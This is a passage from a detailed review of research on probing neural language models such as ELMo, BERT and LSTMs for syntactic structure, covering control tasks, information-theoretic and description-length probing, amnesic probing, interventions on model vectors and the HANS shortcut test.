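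Manning and colleagues also argued that their results "help explain" why these networks had improved results on so many language tasks, but none of their experiments tested this. They showed that the structure was present in networks that did well, but didn't remove it to see whether performance dropped. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) proposed that the improvements came almost entirely from statistics about which words occur together. The researchers trained networks to fill in hidden words in sentences whose words had been put in random order. After further training on particular tasks, the networks still did well on many of them, including some designed to be hard for models that ignore word order. This doesn't contradict the evidence for trees in BERT's vectors, but it suggests that BERT's good results on such tasks are not strong evidence that it relied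 on those trees.

In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Manning went further and compared the process to what a human child does. The experiments give little support to the comparison, because BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens of written English, far more language than any child hears, and used the words on both sides of the one it was predicting.

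## 2019–2021: How much of a probe's score belongs to the probe

Nearly every probing result described so far depends on a classifier that learned from labelled sentences. The structural probe has tens of thousands of weights, and the probes of Zhang and Bowman and of Tenney and colleagues also had hidden layers. Classifiers that large can learn some grammar themselves, as the high scores on untrained LSTMs had already suggested. From 2019 on, researchers proposed several ways to separate the probe's contribution from the network's, and some of them doubted that the separation makes sense.

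### Labels that only memory can predict

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a task with nothing else to learn. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags drawn more often, and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. Here is an invented sentence with both sets of labels:

| | One | chef | cooks | for | the | other | cooks |
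| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real task | number | noun | verb | preposition | determiner | adjective | plural noun |
| Control task | adverb | preposition | adjective | noun | verb | noun | adjective |

A probe needs context to tell the two uses of "cooks" apart in the real task, but the control task arbitrarily labels both as adjectives. ELMo never learned these labels, so the probe can get them right only by identifying the word a vector represents and memorizing that word's label.

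Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging on ELMo's first contextual layer, the results were:

- Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- Probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The probe with the hidden layer has over a million weights, and the linear one has about 46,000. The larger probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real labels and more than 21 points higher on the random ones. Since it could learn arbitrary labels for almost 93% of the words, its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, but that probe also memorised many of the random labels.

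Hewitt and Liang did the same for dependency links. In the real task, the probe picks the word that each word depends on. In the control task, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word to link always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control task, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for a bilinear probe trained with dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training.) A probe with one hidden layer did better on the random links than on the real ones, for a selectivity of −0.7.

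Predicting parts of speech did not require a large probe. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the real score by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, which researchers commonly used to keep probes simple, barely raised the selectivity of probes with hidden layers. For dependency links, though, probes with hidden layers stayed more accurate than bilinear ones, so ELMo probably holds some information about trees that a bilinear probe can't extract.

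The larger probe also made mistakes on company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", often labelling "Systems" as a plural proper noun where the Penn Treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected a sign of plurality and a sign of a proper name separately and combined them itself.

These results weaken the evidence from raw scores of probes with large hidden layers, including Zhang and Bowman's 96.9% for parts of speech. They weaken comparisons between trained and untrained networks less, because those comparisons used the same probe, with the same capacity to memorise, on both. The results also apply to the linear probes of Peters and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, but less strongly.

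### Which layer is best at parts of speech?

Several groups had found that ELMo's first contextual layer is better than its second for predicting parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, but the second layer scored higher on selectivity. They also tested an untrained LSTM that read ELMo's plain word vectors.

| Vectors | Accuracy | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 |
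| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

They suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the plain word vectors, and use that as a shortcut to the word's part of speech. A probe on the second layer is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained network, but it memorises much less, so more of its accuracy must come from something ELMo learned.

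This weakens Peters and colleagues' conclusion that lower layers are better for parts of speech. It doesn't affect dependency links in the same way. With a bilinear probe, ELMo's first layer beat the second by 5 points on accuracy and half a point on selectivity. The second layer came out ahead only with the probe that had a hidden layer.

### Does control accuracy measure the probe?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that the control score, which selectivity treats as a property of the probe, also depends on the network. A probe with hidden layers learned random part-of-speech labels with 69.6% accuracy from GPT-2, a larger successor to GPT, and with 45.7% accuracy from a GPT-2 whose weights they had reset to random values. A linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8% respectively. Training had made the words easier to tell apart, and so made their labels easier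 to memorise.

They also tried prompting, which needs no separate classifier. They gave GPT-2 a series of learned vectors followed by the sentence and the phrase in question, and took the label from its prediction of the next item. On parts of speech this scored 94.3% with the trained network and 13.1% with the random one, where always guessing the most common label scores 12.6%. By that comparison, prompting learns almost nothing by itself and looks like the best of the three methods. The control task is meant to detect the same problem, but it makes prompting look like the worst, with a selectivity of 19.8 compared with 24.4 for the probe with hidden layers and 40.8 for the linear one.

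For the 2018–2019 results, the random network is the more relevant test because it directly measures what training added. On semantic roles, the probe with hidden layers scored 84.1% with the trained GPT-2 and 53.1% with the random one. The gap is much bigger than the one Tenney and colleagues found with ELMo, but Li and colleagues also randomised the word vectors, so their gap includes everything GPT-2 had learned about individual words.

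Researchers still usually choose linear probes, often citing Hewitt and Liang to justify them. For example, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used them in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* to predict which vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead it to the right answer if copied into a run without that reasoning.

### A network can't add information to a sentence

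Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the question itself. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a vector holds about grammar, they argued, then the natural measure is mutual information:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $T$ is the label, such as a word's part of speech, and $R$ is the word's vector. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. In the English data, which has 16 parts of speech, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits. The probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty when given BERT's vector, so it extracted 3.38 bits of information about the label.

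Their argument then runs as follows:

1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence by a fixed calculation. Anyone who has the sentence could run the same calculation, so the vectors can't hold more information about its grammar than the sentence does.
2. Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same vectors. In principle, then, it is possible to work back from the vectors to the sentence, so the vectors can't hold less information either.
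3. The vectors and the sentence therefore hold the same amount of information about the grammar.

Nothing in this argument depends on training. A BERT with random weights would pass both steps, and so would any other network that never merges two sentences. "BERT's vectors contain information about syntax" is therefore true, but it is also true of the plain text. (A single vector from GPT is an exception, since it doesn't depend on later words, but the argument holds for all of a sentence's vectors together.)

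Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most accurate probe is always the best one, however large it is, because a probe can only underestimate the information in a vector. They therefore considered Hewitt and Liang's choice between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that has learned the task a false one. They also saw no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language includes knowing its words. And they pointed out that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Cooks" gets the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, so the best possible probe for a control task is a look-up table.

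The argument is sound, but it refutes only the weakest version of the 2018–2019 claim, which places no limit on the probe. If a trained and an untrained network hold equal information and the same probe does better on the trained one, the information must be easier for the probe to extract there. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and say that future work should properly define "ease of extraction." The structural probe results and the comparisons with random encoders still hold if we read them as claims about how accessible the grammar is.

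### BERT against fixed word vectors in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much BERT's use of context helps. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. They tested English and ten less-studied languages, such as Basque, Tamil and Urdu.

For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and each gain was less than 9% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. In theory, BERT's vector can't contain less information than fastText's, because BERT's identifies the word and therefore the word's fastText vector. Even very good probes with limited data couldn't extract all of that information, which is the problem of accessibility again.

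For the type of a dependency link, BERT beat fastText in every language, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. The words alone remove most of that uncertainty, so even a small percentage can be a large part of what is left. In English, fastText left 1.00 bit and BERT left 0.45, so BERT's context more than halved the remainder. Tenney and colleagues likewise found a large gain on dependencies for ELMo.

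The measurements are therefore evidence against using part-of-speech tagging to test contextual encoders. For instance, Peters and colleagues' accuracies of over 97% for parts of speech mostly reflect how predictable the labels are from the words. The measurements do much less to weaken the evidence that encoders learn links between words.

### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from vectors. Suppose Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, Alice needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability $p$. With the toy probe from the first section, which gave the right answer a probability of 0.88,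 she would need 0.18 bits per word, compared with 1 bit for guessing between two labels.

But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so its cost has to be part of the total. In one version of the method, Alice also sends the probe's weights. In the other, called the online code, the two of them train identical probes as the labels arrive:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 p_{b-1}(\text{label}_j \mid \text{vector}_j)$$

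The first block of $n_1$ labels is 0.1% of the data. Alice sends it without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. She and the receiver then each train a probe on those labels, and she uses its probabilities, $p_1$, to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far to get $p_2$, and continue through all $B$ blocks. If the vectors represent the grammar clearly, the probe learns it from few examples and the later blocks take few bits to send. Zhang and Bowman had done something similar by hand when they cut their probe's training data to 1%.

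The results for ELMo show that description length can reveal differences that accuracy misses. On ELMo's plain word vectors, a large probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer, it was 515 kilobits for the random labels and 96 for the real ones. When Voita and Titov repeated the test on plain word vectors with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of them, but description length was never shorter for the random labels.

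Description length and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently. Encoding the real parts of speech took 96 kilobits with the first layer and 115 with the second, so the first is again better. Hewitt and Liang's reversal of that ranking therefore depends on their choice of measure.

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a randomised ELMo like the one Tenney and colleagues had used. The table gives results for the first contextual layer, with code lengths in kilobits.

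| Task | Accuracy, random ELMo | Accuracy, trained ELMo | Code, plain vectors | Code, random ELMo | Code, trained ELMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
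| Coreference | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

On parts of speech, the trained and random networks differ by about 2 points in accuracy, but the trained one needs a third fewer bits. On constituents, context from the random network saves 6% of the bits, and context from the trained network saves half. With the other version of the method, the random network's saving on constituents is about half the trained network's. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain comes from the architecture, but the trained network has the shorter code on all seven tasks with both versions. This supports what Tenney's and Zhang and Bowman's comparisons with untrained networks had suggested, and it is less open to the objection that the probe itself learned the task.

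Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, addressed a different problem, which arises when a layer is probed on its own. A deep layer may have lost information about which word it represents while still holding useful information from the context. It would then look worse than plain word vectors at predicting parts of speech. Conditional probing measures what the layer adds for a limited probe that already has the plain word vector. By this measure, parts of speech were accessible in deeper layers than researchers had thought. That counts against rankings based on one layer at a time, such as those of Peters and colleagues. It matters less for Tenney, Das and Pavlick, whose probes for BERT's "pipeline" already combined each layer with those below it.

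### Parsing sentences of invented words

These methods don't test whether a probe finds syntax or something that usually goes along with it, such as meaning. In a sentence with "chef", "cooked" and "soup", a probe could link the words correctly because chefs cook and people cook soup. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with invented words like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". In test sentences that people had already parsed, they replaced regular nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with made-up words in the same grammatical form. "The chefs clean the kitchen" might become "The prouks glant the smeeve", which has the same parse tree.

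They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on the nonsense ones. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second, the perceptron probe, learns the same kind of matrix but is trained only to get the tree's links right, not every distance. They applied both probes to BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT.

The perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the nonsense sentences. It still beat all the baselines, and with BERT it beat fastText vectors combined with each word's position by 20.4 points.

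The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by how well its distances matched those in the tree. Their strongest simple baseline gave every sentence the most common tree for its length. BERT's lead over that baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

Simple baselines do well partly because there are few possible answers. Five words can form only 125 different trees if the links have no direction or type, and some of these are much more common than others. With directions and types, there would be over a billion.

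So some of the 82.5% of links that Hewitt and Manning recovered from BERT-large probably came from clues in the words' meanings. But the score may have dropped on nonsense sentences because the network fails to represent the syntax of words it has never seen, or because the probe learned to rely on meaning when that worked in its training sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wanted to train probes on nonsense sentences to find out which, but didn't have enough invented words. They drew no conclusion about how much syntax BERT represents.

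BERT's 20-point lead suggests that its use of context helps a probe find links even without familiar words. The lead doesn't show that training is responsible, because none of the baselines was an untrained BERT, and Hewitt and Manning's random layer had beaten the chain by 11 points on ordinary text. This doesn't affect Gulordava and colleagues' results on nonsense sentences, which came from the network's own choice of word, without a probe.

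### Longer and deeper sentences

By 2025 researchers were applying structural probes to much larger models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* trained the structural probe and a later version that also predicts each link's direction and type. It used layer 16 of BERT-large and of two models that predict the next word, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which have about 7 billion weights each. It tested the probes on ordinary web text and on 80,000 sentences generated to vary one property at a time.

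The distance between linked words affected accuracy most. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points once the two were three words apart. Depth in the tree also mattered, and for links ten levels down the probes did about as well as the models' raw vectors with no probe. The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probes didn't depend on sentences being ordinary. This doesn't contradict the results with invented words, because surprising real words are still familiar.

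The probes also struggled with sentences of the kind Linzen and colleagues had used. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". The number of words fixes the number of links in a tree, so the extra link displaced a correct one, often the link inside "to the cabinet". The probes made more mistakes when "cabinet" agreed with the verb in number, and more when the verb had the wrong form. Probes on BERT were somewhat less prone to the error. Hewitt's four hand-picked examples, in which BERT's vectors placed subject and verb close together, had given a more favourable impression.

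The researchers list several possible reasons. Most links in the training text are between neighbouring words, which may teach a probe to favour such links. The models may represent trees in a form that no linear transformation can recover, or may not represent them accurately.

These results weaken the claim that "entire syntax trees" are embedded in the vectors, because a good average can hide failures on the links that require a tree. Tenney and colleagues' evidence on distant words holds up better, though their probe only had to name the links. The 2025 probes still recovered links far more accurately than the raw vectors or a simple distance rule did, so Hewitt and Manning's basic finding holds for larger models that predict the next word.

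### Predicting the vectors from the grammar

All of these probes go from vectors to labels. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, proposed going the other way. Their "encoding probe" tries to reconstruct a network's vectors from known properties of the words, and they measure the error as the share of variation it leaves unexplained:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}$$

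$SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation in the vectors, and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the part the probe fails to reconstruct. They then remove one set of properties and refit the probe. If removing the grammatical properties raises the error, $SS_{\text{res}}/SS_{\text{tot}}$, from, say, 0.60 to 0.65, then grammar accounts for 5% of the total variation beyond what the remaining properties explain. If a word's identity already covered everything grammar could contribute, the error wouldn't rise.

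For BERT, removing the grammatical properties increased the error even when the probe still had fastText vectors for the words, though removing the fastText vectors increased it more. So grammar contributes to BERT's vectors beyond word identity, but less than the words do. This counters the suspicion that probes infer part of speech from the word alone, and it supports the 2018–2019 claim that contextual encoders represent syntax.

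The method also shows why a high probe score can mislead, since a classifier can find information that hardly shapes a network's vectors. Shen and colleagues examined a speech model that had extra training in transcribing recordings. A conventional probe could still identify the speaker from the model's top layers with better than baseline accuracy, but the speaker's identity accounted for very little of the variation in those layers.

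Their grammatical properties included word position and sentence length, along with parts of speech and tree depth, so some of the contribution may not come from grammar. They didn't test an untrained BERT. The method also only observes the vectors, whereas amnesic probing removes a property from them and checks whether the model's predictions get worse.

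## 2018–2021: Whether the models use the structure that probes find

A network can hold the right information and still give the wrong answer. Basque nouns carry suffixes that mark their role in the sentence, and *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained an LSTM to restore suffixes removed from text. It then trained probes to read grammatical case, number and similar properties from the LSTM's vectors. The probes largely recovered the right information even for words where the LSTM had predicted the wrong suffix. The LSTM either didn't use that information or used it badly, and a probe's score doesn't show which.

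Researchers can test whether a model uses the structure a probe finds by changing the model's internal vectors and checking whether its output changes. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups did this with LSTMs and BERT, and the answer depended on the property, the layer and the task.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether training leaves only useful information in a network's vectors. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From MultiNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help with the task. They trained one group of networks on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of the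 full collection, then probed both for tense on new sentences.

An LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence scored 82.8% on tense when its training data had only one tense and 82.9% when it had both. The scores for subject number (78.8% and 79.5%) and object number (75.5% and 76.1%) were also close. Guessing would score 50%.

Most of this information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the full collection, the tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, whether the task needed the property made almost no difference to the score.

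They also built an artificial task in which the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, so its presence had no bearing on the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" much more often than chance, though less often in small networks, so networks with spare capacity apparently retain some information the task doesn't require.

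These were small networks trained on a narrow task, and the result applies only partly to language models. Tense does help predict words, so representing it is useful to a language model.

### Correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) intervened in the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. They trained probes to predict from the LSTM's vectors whether the main verb would be singular or plural. When the LSTM went on to choose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

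So they stopped the LSTM just after the subject, asked the probe for its prediction, and compared it with the right answer. Then they moved the LSTM's vectors a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error:

$$h' = h - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is the vector, $E$ is the probe's error and $\eta$ is the step size, which they set to 0.5. The toy noun probe from the first section computes $s = x_1 - x_2$. If an encoder wrongly put a noun at (2, 3), the probe would give it a 0.27 probability of being a noun. With the usual error for such a probe, one step would move the vector to about (2.37, 2.63) and raise the probability to 0.43. After a step like this, Giulianelli and colleagues let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence as usual.

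The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava's ordinary test sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense sentences. The second gain is better evidence because it amounts to about 18 sentences out of 369, while the first is only three out of 41.

The experiment shows that the LSTM's later calculations respond to the direction the probe found. If the probe had relied on a feature of the vectors that the LSTM doesn't use, moving the vectors slightly along that direction shouldn't have changed the verb. The experiment doesn't show that the LSTM could have done better unaided, because the probe was given the right answer.

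### Two units that carry number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied the same LSTM without starting from a probe. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and tested agreement on generated sentences. Only two units, when zeroed, consistently reduced accuracy to about chance in the hard cases.

| Sentence type | Intact LSTM (%) | Without the "plural" unit (%) | Without the "singular" unit (%) |
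| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The boys near the car greet the guy" | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
| "The boy near the cars greets the guy" | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| "The boy greets the guy" | 100 | little change | little change |

An LSTM unit updates its memory $C$ at each word $t$ by the rule

$$C_t = f_t \, C_{t-1} + i_t \, \tilde{C}_t$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is new information from the current word, $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep and $i_t$ sets how much of the new information to let in. Both lie between 0 and 1. To carry "plural" from "boys" to "greet", a unit has to write it down at "boys" and then hold $f$ near 1 and $i$ near 0, so that "car" can't overwrite it. Lakretz and colleagues plotted these values and found that both units largely follow this pattern.

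The number units need a signal for when to keep their stored value and when to drop it. To look for its source, the researchers trained a linear model to predict how deep each word sits in the sentence's structure, and picked out the units it relied on most. One of these units stays active from the subject until its verb, even when another verb comes in between, and then drops sharply. Its connections push the number units' $f$ towards 1 and their $i$ towards 0, and they are among the strongest that either number unit receives. A simple rule, such as copying the number of the first noun, would not easily explain this behavior, and the finding is as close as the early work came to showing a language model using sentence structure step by step.

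The same experiment shows how a probe can mislead. With the two number units left out, a linear probe could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network for a few words. Its predictions flipped once a noun of the other number appeared, because these other units record only the number of the most recent noun. The network does use these units, since disabling ten of them together damaged agreement in easy sentences. But it would be wrong to conclude from the probe's early success that they store the subject's number.

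### Deleting a property from BERT

BERT has no such convenient pair of units that anyone had identified, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed whole properties from its vectors. In the main experiment they worked on the last layer, just before BERT turns its vectors into words:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the vectors.
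2. Delete from every vector the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, delete its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does no more than a point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's own word-prediction layer and count how often it names the right word.
5. Repeat the measurement after deleting the same number of random directions.

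To delete a single direction $w$ from a vector $h$, compute

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w} \, w$$

where $w \cdot h$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The toy probe had weights (1, −1), so $w \cdot w$ is 2:

| Word | Vector | $w \cdot h$ | Vector after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chef | (3, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) |
| store | (4, 2) | 2 | (3, 3) |
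| ran | (1, 3) | −2 | (2, 2) |
| ate | (2, 4) | −2 | (3, 3) |

No probe can now separate the nouns from the verbs. "Chef" and "store" still differ, but "chef" and "ran" have become identical, so a model could not choose between them. Step 4 measures this kind of damage.

The vectors in the real experiment have 768 entries. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly because they were visible in its input.

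| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word prediction after random deletion | Word prediction after deleting the property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
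| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The clearest result came from removing information about the 12 parts of speech, which lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points. Removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Surprisingly, BERT predicted words slightly better without information about phrase boundaries, even though a probe finds them easily.

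We can learn almost nothing from the test about dependency links, because it deletes 738 of the vector's 768 directions. Deleting that many ruins the vector whatever they encode, and deleting random directions did nearly as much harm.

The damage was also uneven across kinds of words. In a version of the test where BERT had to fill in hidden words, as it does in training, deleting information about the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. On nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. Where the right word was "and" or "of", the altered BERT predicted words like "rotate" or "say". This makes sense if part of speech mostly tells BERT that a small grammatical word belongs in the gap, since knowing that a word is a noun still leaves thousands to choose from.

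Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy doesn't track importance, and reported a rank correlation near zero between the two across the six properties. That correlation is weak evidence, because six points are very few and the properties lost very different numbers of directions, which the researchers themselves say makes it hard to rank them by importance. Without dependency links, where the deletion left almost nothing, the correlation among the remaining five is 0.6. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since a single property that is easy to read and makes no difference is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't imply importance.

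Even that example has a limit, because the main experiment concerns only the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT uses phrase boundaries earlier, and when they deleted them from middle layers, hidden-word prediction did suffer a little. They also looked again at Tenney, Das and Pavlick's finding that BERT handles parts of speech early. With visible words, deleting parts of speech did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where it cost 41 points. With hidden words, layers around 3 mattered, and so did layer 12. Tenney and colleagues had located the layers where a probe can read a property, which needn't be the layers where BERT depends on it. (They also used the larger BERT, so the two sets of layers don't line up exactly.)

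However, a property deleted from an earlier layer can return in later ones. After parts of speech were deleted from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below usual. The method deletes only what a linear probe can detect, and BERT's later layers can rebuild the property from what is left.

### More precise ways to delete

The original method deletes too much. Each round removes up to one direction per label, and the directions become increasingly arbitrary after many rounds. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two newer methods that remove only one direction per label.

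Mean projection takes the average vector of the words with a given label and subtracts the average of all the others. In the toy example, the nouns average (3.5, 1.5) and the verbs (1.5, 3.5), so the difference is (2, −2), the same direction the probe found. LEACE is a more elaborate method that is mathematically proven to remove all linear information about the property.

The table gives the share of visible words that BERT still named correctly, from the same starting point of 94.1%.

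| Property | Original method, repeated | As many random directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of dependency link | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

In the repeat, the original method failed its own control for two of the three properties, because deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the grammatical ones. The newer methods removed only 12 to 45 directions. Deleting that many at random lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so nearly all of the damage from these methods comes from removing the property itself. The same held when BERT had to fill in hidden words. Mean projection lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 44.6% for dependency links, 34.2% for the 45 tags and 48.6% for the 12 tags.

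The conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech and types of link therefore still holds, on much better evidence than in 2020, but the effect is smaller. Removing the types of link lowers performance on visible words by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the first experiment, and the 45 part-of-speech tags now matter more than the types of link.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't get the data for named entities or phrase boundaries, so neither study used the better tools to check the most striking claim, that BERT encodes phrase boundaries but doesn't use them at the end. They doubted that repeating those tests would show anything new. They report single runs, though they say the repeat runs they did gave similar results.

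### Word overlap instead of grammar

A fine-tuned BERT (one trained further on a labelled task) could fail to use its knowledge of grammar for a different reason. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on natural language inference were relying on shortcuts. They wrote HANS, a test set of sentence pairs on which three of these shortcuts give the wrong answer about half the time.

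| Shortcut | First sentence | What the shortcut wrongly concludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anything made of the same words follows | "The doctor was paid by the actor." | "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Any unbroken run of words follows | "The doctor near the actor danced." | "The actor danced." |
| Any complete phrase follows | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." | "The artist slept." |

BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, it was almost always right when the second sentence followed from the first, but scored far below the 50% chance level when it didn't. It scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

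The pairs are a fair test, since three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of them. Paid online workers averaged only 76%, but they were about as accurate when the second sentence followed from the first as when it didn't, so they weren't relying on the shortcuts.

McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data, not a lack of grammatical knowledge in BERT. Another researcher had shown that the same version of BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, and they thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset had erased this ability. But the training data gave the model little reason to use it. MultiNLI contains 2,158 examples that fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, which a network can handle with another shortcut.

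The results for SPINN, another network they tested, support this reading. SPINN receives a parse tree of each sentence as part of its input, so it certainly had the structure. It did somewhat better than the others on two of the three shortcuts but still failed most of the cases that contradict them.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of its original size, and BERT did very well on HANS. To check whether it had memorised the sentence patterns, they also trained it with some patterns held back. BERT handled some of the unseen patterns, but it scored 0% on passive sentences whose conclusion did follow, perhaps because every passive in the added pairs had a conclusion that did not. The added pairs improved BERT's performance but did not reliably teach it the grammar.

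HANS involves no intervention on the model, so it can't show directly that BERT did not use a representation it had. Still, it is a serious problem for Manning and colleagues' argument that BERT's syntax helps explain its success on language tasks. BERT had succeeded at natural language inference, the task HANS tests, but it scored below chance on the sentences where syntax decided the answer.

Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, reviewed this literature and found its results hard to reconcile, with syntax seeming to be "simultaneously dead and alive" inside the models. They attributed much of the conflict to unclear questions. Agreement tests examine a model's word choices, probes its vectors, and inference tests its behavior after fine-tuning, and these need not agree. Kulmizev and Nivre also distinguished sentence structure from the devices that signal it, such as word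 order and verb endings. Giulianelli's correction altered one such signal, grammatical number, but not the structure itself.

### Changing the parse

In 2021, two groups tested whether models use the syntax tree by changing it in the models' representations. Deleting a property can only show that predictions get worse, which may happen for many reasons. Replacing one structure with another is a much more specific test, because the grammar determines which words should become more likely.

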